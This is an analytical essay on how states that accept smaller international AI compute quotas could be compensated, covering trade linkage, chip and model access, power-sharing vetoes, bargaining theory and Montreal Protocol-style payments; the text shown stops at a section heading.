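# Compensating states that accept smaller AI compute quotas: side payments and issue linkage

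## Compute quotas, unequal shares and the inducements proposed

An international cap on AI compute is a proposed type of agreement in which governments would limit the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train and run AI systems. No such cap exists. Researchers who favour one point out that the most capable systems need thousands of specialised, expensive chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips. Under a cap, each state would have a compute quota, the amount of AI compute it may hold or use.

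The United States holds several times as much AI compute as China, so a cap based on present holdings would require China to formally accept that gap. China might refuse, or it might want something in return, such as chips, access to the best American models, technology, lower tariffs or a promise about its security. An inducement is any benefit that others offer a state for accepting a smaller quota. All inducements raise two concerns. The first is credibility, meaning how far the recipient can rely on getting the benefit and keeping it. The second is cap erosion, meaning that the inducement may restore the capability that the cap was supposed to limit.

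### How much compute each side has

Because chips differ greatly in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure each chip against one Nvidia H100. The H100 and its upgrade, the H200, belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Newer chips outperform Hopper, but in December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still found mainly Hopper chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek rated Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at 60 percent of an H100. By that rating, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs count as 6,000 H100-equivalents.

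The choice of how to measure compute matters. The H200 resembles the H100 but has faster memory access, which helps in training. If a treaty based quotas only on arithmetic speed, the two chips would count about the same, and a state could gain training capacity by replacing H100s with H200s without using any more of its quota.

Estimates of national compute usually start from chip sales or known data centres, convert the chips to a common unit and add them up. For mid-2025, the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* gives the United States 74 percent of global AI computing power and China 14 percent, a ratio of a little over five to one. S&P Global's *Geopolitics of Data Sovereignty and Data Center Security* instead compares the data-centre power available to IT equipment, and gives the United States 39 percent and China 22 percent, a ratio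 of less than two to one. But electricity is a poor measure of AI compute, because it includes power for ordinary servers and doesn't account for differences in chip efficiency.

Other figures are higher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose plan is discussed below, assumes holdings of 80 and 8 percent before any deal, a ratio of ten to one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an Institute for Progress analysis that assumes a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute. That figure is second-hand and excludes other uses of chips. For AI chips as a whole, a ratio between five and ten to one seems reasonable, though there is considerable uncertainty about who controls which chips. Heffernan also mentions accusations, which China's embassy called unfounded, that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries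 such as Thailand. If firms do rent chips abroad, counting by territory and counting by user will give different shares, and a treaty would have to specify which count applies.

### Why a freeze locks in the gap

By the Atlantic Council's figures, the United States has 74 of every 100 units of the world's AI compute and China has 14. A treaty that froze these shares would preserve that ratio, and so would one that halved every country's holdings, to 37 and 7 units. Only a rule that cut the larger holder's compute by a greater proportion would reduce the ratio. Capping both countries at China's present level would do so, but the United States would have to switch off about four-fifths of its AI compute, and it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that.

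A freeze also stops growth, which would affect the two countries differently. Beijing is preparing to spend around $295 billion over five years on data centres, with local suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the technology, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, though the plan is at an early stage and may change. Bloomberg compares this with the $725 billion that leading American companies are putting into AI in 2026 alone. The United States would therefore forgo more investment, but China would lose its route to catching up, which may matter more to Beijing than the money.

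American export controls have contributed to the gap by keeping the best chips out of China, so a treaty that froze present holdings would have Beijing agree to a restriction it now contests. Some American analysts would welcome that result. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) argues that export rules should protect America's lead in total compute instead of trying to keep Chinese buyers a chip generation behind. For anyone who holds that view, accepting a lower ratio of American to Chinese compute would be a serious loss.

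### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

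The draft limits training runs by FLOP, the number of elementary calculations a run performs. It prohibits runs above a threshold of, for example, 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

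An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps half of that in practice. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 and about four years to reach 10^24. A small cluster outside the monitoring regime could therefore cross the lower threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the upper one, unless better algorithms let it do more with the same number of operations. The draft restricts research on such algorithms for this reason.

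These thresholds are the same for every state, although states own very unequal numbers of chips. They limit the size of a training run, not the number of chips a country owns, so they are not strictly national quotas. Existing AI applications continue, so a country with five times as many chips can still serve roughly five times as many users.

As inducements to join, Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions and visa bans for states that these benefits fail to persuade. The two leading powers, the United States and China, gain control as the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each may verify the other's compliance by its own means. Otherwise, the draft agreement relies on fear of extinction, since a government that believes the extinction argument needs little inducement to stop. The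 draft's abstract acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Plan A and its division of compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China slow AI development but keep building compute, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

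Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (the planners expect to find 98.5 percent) and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. A ceiling on AI capability would then rise at the same time and rate for both countries, and companies could keep training and selling models below it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, companies would also have to publish what happens in their frontier training centres, including architectures and training methods.

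Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes the division of compute in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. It estimates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The last column below applies that growth to the shares.

| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Approximate growth in holdings |
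|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

Everybody ends up with vastly more compute than before, but the American lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one, so the United States accepts a smaller relative share than it had. China is compensated with a larger quota under the cap, published algorithms and the right to inspect American data centres. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is losing the race in the scenario, so an enforced tie favours it. The United States can monitor almost all of China's chips and regulate its own companies without fear of being overtaken. If the deal collapsed, reserves in the old 80 to 8 proportion would remain. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth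 those systems create.

Forethought raises the objection that this does too much for China. If the agreement broke down and both sides kept their new data centres, China would enter the race much closer to the United States than it is today. Even if the data centres did not survive, China would keep the published algorithms and probably the advances in chip technology. Its industrial strength might then let it win the race, which Forethought regards as a likely path to a single global dictator. Forethought still calls the objection "far from decisive", because it thinks the plan reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

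Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features of Plan A that attract Beijing are the ones most likely to defeat it in Washington, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors responds to a similar critique by arguing that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the party in front. He accepts that the case for Chinese consent weakens if China catches up, but adds that American consent would then become more plausible.

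The reply explains why Beijing might sign. It gives Washington a reason to sign only if China has closed the gap, and in that case Beijing's own motive weakens. Friedman's point still seems to describe the bargaining problem, because whatever makes one government keener tends to make the other more reluctant. An incentive from outside the cap may have to make up the difference. The critique also raises a more practical objection, that Plan A explains at length how to make compute visible but gives little detail on how the parties would decide which uses to allow. A government can hardly judge what a quota is worth to it, or what to ask for in return for a smaller one, before it knows what it may do with the chips.

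### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from agreeing on such terms. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expects it to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese text refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange in November. Both quoted passages describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on compute.

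Specialists who spoke to Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a mechanism for notifying incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country, but not comprehensive governance of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said any cooperation is complicated by China being behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Xi and Trump also plan to attend the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting, due to be held in Shenzhen, China, in November.

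Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the summit produced trade concessions, including a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion, a trade council and an extension of the outcomes of earlier talks in Kuala Lumpur. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had already agreed to extend their trade truce by two months beyond its expiry on 10 November. The AI dialogue and the tariff cuts are part of the same eight-point consensus, but Mint does not report that either was conditional on the other.

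### Side payments, linkage and the five kinds of inducement

Issue linkage makes agreement on one matter depend on concessions in another. Washington would have linked tariffs to compute if it had told Beijing that the tariffs would fall only if China accepted a compute quota. A side payment is money, goods or services that the parties add to an agreement to make it acceptable, such as a fund that pays a state for data centres it does not build. The two categories sometimes overlap, since a tariff cut can be both.

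Proposals for compensating a state with a smaller quota draw on five kinds of inducement. The examples here are hypothetical.

- Relief from export controls: the United States licenses the sale of H200 chips to Chinese companies, up to the limit of China's quota.
- Access to frontier models: Chinese hospitals and universities receive a ten-year right to use the best American models over the internet, at the price American customers pay.
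- Technology: American firms license designs for efficient data-centre cooling and send engineers to help install it.
- Trade concessions: Washington lowers its tariffs on Chinese batteries for as long as China stays within its quota.
- Security assurances, which are promises to protect a state or not to threaten or attack it: each party undertakes not to attack or sabotage the data centres that the other has declared to inspectors.

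Chips and model access give the recipient AI capability, which the cap is meant to restrict, so they carry the greatest risk of eroding it. Tariff cuts and security promises add much less capability, but they are less credible because a later president can reverse a tariff cut or disown a promise but can't take back chips that have already arrived in China.

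## Testing whether an inducement can buy acceptance

An inducement can win agreement only if both the state that receives it and the state that provides it end up better off than they would be without a deal. In a hypothetical example, a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents is divided into a quota of 15 million for the larger state and 5 million for the smaller one. Without the cap, the smaller state would have reached 8 million, so accepting its quota means giving up 3 million. The values below are also hypothetical and use arbitrary units.

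### What each side needs from the deal

The smaller state compares the deal with refusal. Call the value of living under its quota Q, the value of the inducement B, the probability that the inducement arrives p, and the value of having no deal N. The state accepts if

Q + pB ≥ N

The difference between N and Q is the state's loss from accepting the quota. The value of the inducement, multiplied by the chance that it is delivered, must be at least as large as that loss. Q includes anything the state gains from the limits on its rival and from a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, so the loss is smaller for a government that takes that risk seriously.

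Suppose the smaller state's loss is 60 and the larger state offers something worth 80. If the smaller state sees a 70 percent chance of delivery, it values the offer at 56 and refuses, but at 80 percent it values the offer at 64 and accepts. The break-even probability is 75 percent. To win acceptance at 70 percent, the larger state would have to raise its offer to about 86. It might be cheaper to make delivery more certain, for example by having a third party hold money in escrow or by delivering in phases.

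The two sides may also disagree about p. An American president who intends to keep his promise might value the offer at nearly 80 and conclude from a refusal that Beijing never wanted a deal. Beijing, thinking of his successor, might value the same offer at 50. The condition also assumes that the state cares only about the average outcome. Even if p is 80 percent, the state has a one-in-five chance of losing 60 and getting nothing in return, and a cautious government would want extra compensation for that risk.

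The payer should make the offer only if its gain from the smaller state's restraint exceeds the cost of the inducement plus the harm from cap erosion. If the gain is 100 and the inducement costs 80, the harm must be below 20.

### The erosion ratio

One way to estimate that harm is the erosion ratio, which is the compute the smaller state regains through an inducement divided by the compute it gave up. In the example, the state gave up 3 million H100-equivalents, so an inducement that restores 600,000 has a ratio of 0.2. At a ratio of 1, the state has all the capability it would have had without a deal and also keeps the payment.

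Some inducements restore capability without delivering any chips, so the calculation needs a rough conversion into H100-equivalents:

| Inducement | Compute regained | Erosion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cut | About zero | About 0 |
| Chips that do not count towards the quota | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Use of the larger state's AI models over the internet | 600,000 | 0.2 |
| Technology that lets 5 million units do the work of 5.9 million | 900,000 | 0.3 |
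| All four together | 1.8 million | 0.6 |

Together, these undo more than half of the restriction, though each looks tolerable alone. If harm is proportional to the ratio, and a ratio of 1 wipes out the payer's entire gain of 100, then a payer that spends 80 can tolerate a ratio of at most 0.2, which the full package would far exceed.

Harm may not be proportional, though. Suppose the capability the payer fears most requires 6 million H100-equivalents. An inducement that restores 1 million has a ratio of 0.33, but it takes the smaller state from 5 million to 6 million and defeats the main purpose of the cap. The ratio also doesn't distinguish a year's access to a model from a permanent transfer of chips, although the payer can end the access and can't easily recover the chips. The ratio is useful for a first comparison, but a government would still have to ask what the regained compute could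 do and for how long.

Compute is poor compensation for giving up compute. The smaller state would value the extra chips highly, but largely for the same reason that the larger state doesn't want it to have them. A good inducement is worth much more to the recipient than what the provider gives up in money and security, so it is usually something other than compute.

### How linking issues can create or destroy a deal

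Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, apply the economic theory of exchange to this search. They observe that most well-known linkages of their time looked like attempts by strong countries to use their bargaining power from one area in another. But linkage can also benefit both sides by letting countries complete agreements that neither would accept issue by issue. Vaaßen, reviewing the literature, summarises their argument as a case for using linkage to get around disputes over how to divide the gains when side payments are unavailable. This fits Washington and Beijing fairly well, since Congress seems unlikely to approve cash for China but might accept lower tariffs.

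*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement (the set of deals both sides prefer to no deal), or shrink or destroy it. The following figures show both effects and treat every promise as certain.

| | Larger state | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Compute quota alone | +100 | −60 |
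| Tariff cut alone | −20 | +70 |
| Quota and tariff cut | +80 | +10 |
| Quota, tariff cut and an end to American arms sales to Taiwan | −70 | +90 |

The smaller state would reject the quota alone and the larger state would reject the tariff cut alone, but both gain from accepting the two together. Adding arms sales makes the package better for the smaller state but unacceptable to the larger one. Dropping arms sales would then restore the deal, unless the smaller state had already publicly demanded them.

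The tariff cut in the successful package is worth 70 to the smaller state, against a loss of 60, so the state needs to be about 86 percent sure that the tariffs will stay down. Linkage therefore helps make a payment large enough but doesn't make it credible. It also makes negotiations harder to manage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that both earlier works warned of higher transaction costs, the time and effort that bargaining takes. A linked deal on tariffs and compute would need trade officials, security officials and probably legislators to agree on the same package.

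Adding parties can help as well. Sebenius gives the example of a business whose owner wants more than a buyer will pay, because the buyer dislikes the risk more than the owner. If the buyer brings in partners who split the proceeds, each carries a small part of the risk and the group can offer more. Several governments could share the financial risk of a compensation fund in this way. They couldn't share the risk of cap erosion as easily, because a rival that regained its compute would threaten all of them.

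A payer can also make refusal worse for the smaller state, which lowers N instead of adding a benefit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal of this kind, in which an international body would certify states that meet AI safety standards and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The paper also cites earlier research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. A threat of exclusion might work well on a country that depends on imported AI, but it has less force against China, which has its own developers and chip makers and could retaliate.

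### Why a state may refuse a generous offer

States sometimes fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, even though they can add payments and link issues. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why this happens with war, where fighting is costly and there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. He concludes that rational governments fail to reach one mainly because they have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or because they can't commit to keeping the settlement.

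The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 illustrates the information problem. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by explaining how it planned to fight, but that would have made the plan less likely to work. A state negotiating over compute could face a similar difficulty. To prove that it would have reached 8 million H100-equivalents, it might have to reveal suppliers that its rival could then cut off. Without proof, the rival may reasonably suspect exaggeration. Under a quota of 5 million, a state that would have reached 8 million gives up 3 million, but if it claims it would have reached 10 million, it can say it is giving up 5 million. It can then ask for more money, and any compute it regains will look like a smaller fraction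 of its sacrifice.

The commitment problem can remain even when both sides know all the facts. In Fearon's model, state A is about to become stronger than state B. Each year A proposes how to divide something worth 1, and B either accepts or fights a war whose winner takes everything from then on. Assume B values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's, so keeping all of it forever is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning now but only a 30 percent chance from next year on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1.

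- If B fights now, it expects half of 10, minus the cost of 1, which is 4.
- If B waits, A can give it everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year A will offer only as much as B could then get by fighting: 30 percent of 10, minus 1, or 2. Seen from today, that is worth 1.8, so waiting is worth 2.8.

B therefore fights, even though A has offered it the largest possible payment this year. Both would be better off if A could promise to keep sharing generously, but B knows that A will have no reason to do so once it is stronger. If B's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, waiting would be worth 4.15 and B would accept. In general, with w₁ and w₂ as A's chances of winning now and later, d as the weight B gives to next year and c as B's cost of war, B fights if

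d·w₂ − w₁ > c(1 − d)²

In the first case the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.01.

Refusing a compute quota normally means continuing to build data centres, which is much less drastic than war, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but the reasoning does. Suppose the larger state promises its payment of 80 in eight annual instalments of 10. At first, the smaller state can respond to a missed instalment by leaving the agreement and resuming its build-up. That threat weakens as its chip factories lose orders and the larger state keeps three times as much compute. If the threat no longer deters the larger state after three years, the larger state can stop paying, and the smaller state will have received 30 for a loss of 60. A government that foresees this will refuse at the start. Even if every instalment were doubled, it would only break even.

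The probability of delivery thus depends partly on the quota itself. Suppose that reducing the quota from 5 million to 4 million raises the loss from 60 to 80 and lowers the probability of delivery from 75 to 50 percent. The necessary inducement then doubles, from 80 to 160. A payer that pushes for a very small quota may be unable to afford a large enough inducement.

Finland faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. He thinks this may have contributed to the Winter War, which both sides wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and failed bargains over things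 that affect future power, which would make the problem much wider than disputes over territory.

A longer agreement can be harder to reach. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into a bargaining phase, in which states settle the terms, and an enforcement phase, in which each is tempted to cheat. It disputes the usual view that cooperation becomes easier when states care more about the future. A cap expected to last for decades gives both sides more to lose from cheating, but it also gives them more reason to hold out for a better share. Beijing might accept a quota of 5 million for two years but reject the same quota as a permanent settlement.

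### Gradual and sudden shifts in power

How much a smaller quota weakens a state depends on how compute translates into power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies a version of this question in which states bargain over territory that improves their chances in war. He finds that they can avoid war if neither is attracted to risk, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and a small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. One state may then give up territory in pieces, each too small to be worth fighting over.

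If a little extra territory changes the odds a lot, the initially weaker state loses nearly everything over time. If it changes them only a little, the two states usually settle at a stable and roughly equal division.

Even gradual shifts in power make it harder to compensate a state for a concession. The simplest version of the model keeps the 90 percent weight on next year and sets the cost of war at 1. If the territory has no military value, the weaker state concedes 10 percent of it immediately. If the territory adds to military power, the state concedes only 1 percent in the first year and takes ten years to reach 10 percent. By the same reasoning, a state might accept fairly little for a commercial concession but demand far more for giving up an equally profitable amount of compute.

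Bargaining can break down if a small transfer causes a jump in power. In one of Fearon's examples, a state becomes much more dangerous once it gains ground on the far side of a river or mountain range. The stronger state might promise not to exploit the advantage, but the weaker one has no reason to believe it and may prefer to fight before giving anything up.

Compute is easy to divide, but the condition that power changes smoothly with it may not hold. If AI capability rises steadily with compute, the smaller state loses a little influence with each million H100-equivalents it gives up, and the two sides could move in small steps. But above some level of compute, AI systems might be able to do most AI research themselves, so that a state above that level would keep widening its lead over a state below it. If the level were 6 million, the smaller state could give up the first 2 million of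 its 3 million at a moderate price and refuse to give up the last million at any price. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be, and governments that disagree about it will value the same quota very differently.

One remedy is to reduce the power shift itself. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may have reason to limit or transfer the sources of its new strength to prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. Critics of the commitment argument go further and ask why states wouldn't simply negotiate over the dangerous capability, for instance by abandoning a weapons programme.

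A compute cap already does some of this, because it holds the larger state to 15 million. Whether that reassures the smaller state depends on whether it can verify the limit and whether a lead of 15 million to 5 million already lets the larger state dominate it. If the lead is already that large, freezing it won't help, and the smaller state will want something that gives it lasting leverage.

### Sharing benefits or sharing power

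Benefit-sharing gives another state something useful without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Money, medical technology and monitored access to AI models usually count as benefit-sharing. Power-sharing significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the giver, for example by handing over offensive military technology or the weights of a leading model (the numbers that make up the trained system), or by giving the recipient a veto over the deployment of new models. The boundary is blurred, since a large and irrevocable flow of money can eventually buy power.

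Most proposals for attracting states to an AI treaty rely mainly on benefits. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions for distributing AI resources and technology to countries not at the frontier, offering trade incentives, and creating joint research laboratories. Such benefits might be enough for a country with no prospect of building leading models, but China has that prospect and would give up some of its ability to resist the United States later.

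The main argument for offering China a share of power is that, without it, Beijing may fear that Washington will accept Chinese restraint, keep sole control of the most advanced AI and then break its promises. Inspections, a record of keeping promises and agreed penalties normally make commitments more credible. But penalties work only if somebody can impose them, and a state with sufficiently powerful AI might have nothing to fear from any of these measures. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. The prospect of future cooperation doesn't deter them if one shot ends the relationship. In the extreme case, a rival that expected to become helpless might attack the leading state's data centres while it still could.

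The objection is that Washington would be giving China power in exchange for limits on Chinese power. This objection seems decisive for some transfers. Model weights can't be recalled once another government has copied them, and if they saved China the work of 3 million H100-equivalents, the erosion ratio would be 1. Unrestricted chips outside the quota have the same problem. Forethought's criticism of Plan A is a version of this objection.

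But power over a rival's decisions is different from AI capability. Suppose neither state could begin a very large training run without the other's consent. China would gain leverage over the United States but no compute, so the erosion ratio would be zero. If Washington stopped paying, Beijing could withhold its consent to the next such American run. This would address the enforcement problem more directly than a larger payment would.

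If the veto existed only on paper, the United States could ignore it when it mattered most. To prevent this, the chips themselves would have to block large training runs that lacked approval from both governments, or inspectors would need some other way to stop a run quickly. Scholefield and colleagues caution that even hardware for tracking chips and detecting unauthorised use needs more research and may require governments to replace or modify existing chips. Beijing would also have to trust that no large American cluster lay outside the system.

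How much a Chinese veto over large American training runs would hurt Washington depends on why it wants the cap. If it fears losing control of AI and wants both countries to slow down, the veto would hurt relatively little, since Washington would be delaying many of those runs anyway. If it mainly wants to preserve its lead, the veto threatens that lead. The gain of 100 in the earlier figures could then easily disappear, leaving Washington no reason to make the deal.

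An offer of power may also encourage the expansion it is supposed to stop, because governments that expect large rewards for restraint have a reason to expand their AI programmes before negotiations begin. The smaller state could build faster, raise its projected holdings above 8 million and demand a larger share of control in return for stopping. An early agreement on how to count each side's compute would leave less time for this, but Beijing has little reason to accept a count before it knows what Washington will offer.

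## Putting a price on forgone compute

In the earlier example, the smaller state gives up 3 million H100-equivalents, and its loss is given as 60 arbitrary units. A real offer needs a sum in dollars and a way of calculating it that both governments can accept. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, provides an established method. Since 1991, its richer members have paid its poorer ones, including China, for the cost of complying.

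### How the Montreal Protocol pays for compliance

Zhao and Ortolano report in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that Chinese ministries agreed China would not sign the 1987 Montreal Protocol until it included a specific promise of money. China had considerable bargaining power because it was the developing world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals and could expand quickly. Together with India, it lobbied for a fund, which governments agreed to create in 1990. China ratified the amended treaty a year later. The money was the main incentive, but China would also have lost export markets for its refrigerators by staying out, because members could not trade the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members.

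*Article 10* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, requires the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. An incremental cost is the extra net cost a state bears by complying with an agreement. The word "agreed" means that governments negotiate the figure. Developed countries contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues, and a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries supervises the spending. If the treaty's members can't reach consensus on the Fund, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the terms alone.

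UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* covers new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, and raw materials that cost more than the old ones. It also covers plants that close early or stand idle, subject to cut-off dates. The Fund takes savings into account, does not pay twice for the same item, and pays recurring costs only for a transition period.

Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment and $200,000 on training and licences. Its new coolant costs $300,000 a year more than the old one but saves $100,000 a year on energy. Over a two-year transition, the incremental cost is $1.6 million. The factory's profits don't enter the calculation, because it goes on making refrigerators.

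The Fund also applies cost-effectiveness thresholds, which cap what it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated. The caps vary by industry because the cost of eliminating chemicals does. The approvals in UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) work out at about $1.20 per kilogram for halons, used in fire extinguishers, $7.50 for foams and $12 for refrigeration, with each kilogram weighted by the damage it does to ozone. The World Bank (2014) reports that in one large Chinese programme, contracts went each year to the companies that bid the lowest cost per kilogram.

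Closing chemical plants outright was cheaper. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to shut all its production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, and promised India $82 million for a similar closure. China produced 50,351 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1997, according to the World Bank, so the price was about $3 per kilogram of annual output. China closed its last six plants in July 2007, two and a half years ahead of schedule.

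A larger deal followed in 2013 for HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many uses. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* puts the maximum payment at $385 million, while UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) puts it at $380 million. China would receive $95 million over the first four years, and the Fund would verify its progress before awarding more. China also had to retire idle capacity and stop plants that took the money from switching to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty doesn't control. A compute agreement would need a similar rule to stop a state from taking payment for closing an AI data centre and then reusing its chips under another label.

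The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, a separate agreement on China's use of HCFCs, tied payment to verified results. It provided $270 million over 2011–2015 in annual tranches. To receive the next tranche, China had to show through independent verification that it had met its limits and submit a check on a random sample of at least 5 percent of the manufacturing lines converted that year. The Fund could deduct a set amount for each kilogram by which China missed its target. The schedule still put about 59 percent of the money in 2011 and 2012, before the first limit applied in 2013. Factories had to buy new equipment before they could stop using the old chemicals, so the donors took some risk at the start.

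According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, and the Fund approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion. In November 1999, donors still owed about an eighth of what they had pledged for 1991–1998. Zhao and Ortolano found that Chinese officials wanted to phase out the chemicals early, partly because they feared the money would stop if rich countries lost interest.

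That fear looks reasonable today. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. According to allAfrica, the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. If governments fall this far short on a popular and fairly cheap treaty, a state that gives up compute should probably heavily discount a long series of promised payments.

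### What 3 million H100-equivalents are worth

The natural starting point for pricing compute is the rental market, where cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip. Three million H100-equivalents running all year (8,760 hours) provide 26.3 billion chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, they would earn about $52.6 billion.

A state that doesn't build this capacity also avoids its costs, and the Fund's method would subtract them. The following estimates are rough:

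- Hardware: Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s implies about $31,000 each, or $94 billion for 3 million. Over a five-year life, that is $18.8 billion a year.
- Electricity: if each unit draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is $2.9 billion.
- Buildings, staff and maintenance: an assumed $6 billion a year.

These add up to about $27.7 billion, leaving a net value of $24.9 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the rent and on how many hours the owners can sell. For simplicity, the last column keeps costs the same when the chips are in use only 70 percent of the time.

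| Rent per hour | Gross value, full use | Net value, full use | Net value, 70 percent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $39.4 billion | $11.7 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| $2.00 | $52.6 billion | $24.9 billion | $9.1 billion |
| $3.00 | $78.8 billion | $51.1 billion | $27.5 billion |

At $2 and full use, the net loss in a single year is more than six times the $3.90 billion that the Multilateral Fund disbursed in its first 35 years. A compute fund that paid the gross amount would spend that much in 27 days, so it would need far greater political commitment than the ozone fund.

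If a government has already bought the 3 million units, switching them off doesn't save the $18.8 billion a year for hardware unless it can sell them. Without a buyer, its net loss rises from $24.9 billion to about $43.6 billion. Compensating a state for not adding chips therefore costs much less than compensating it for shutting down chips it already owns, which is one reason to conclude an agreement before the smaller state builds more.

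Costs in China may differ a lot from these. By DeepSeek's rating, the same capacity would take 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which have a different price and power consumption. Export controls also make compute scarcer in China, which could push rental prices there above American ones. The two governments would have to choose whose prices to use.

They would also have to decide how long the payments last. The Fund covers recurring costs only until a factory has adjusted, but a state under a quota gives up compute every year. Rents for a given amount of computing power tend to fall as chips improve, while the amount the state would have built grows. If rents fell by 30 percent a year and the forgone compute rose by 40 percent, its gross value would hardly change from one year to the next. Ten years at $24.9 billion a year would then come to roughly $250 billion.

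### What the market price leaves out

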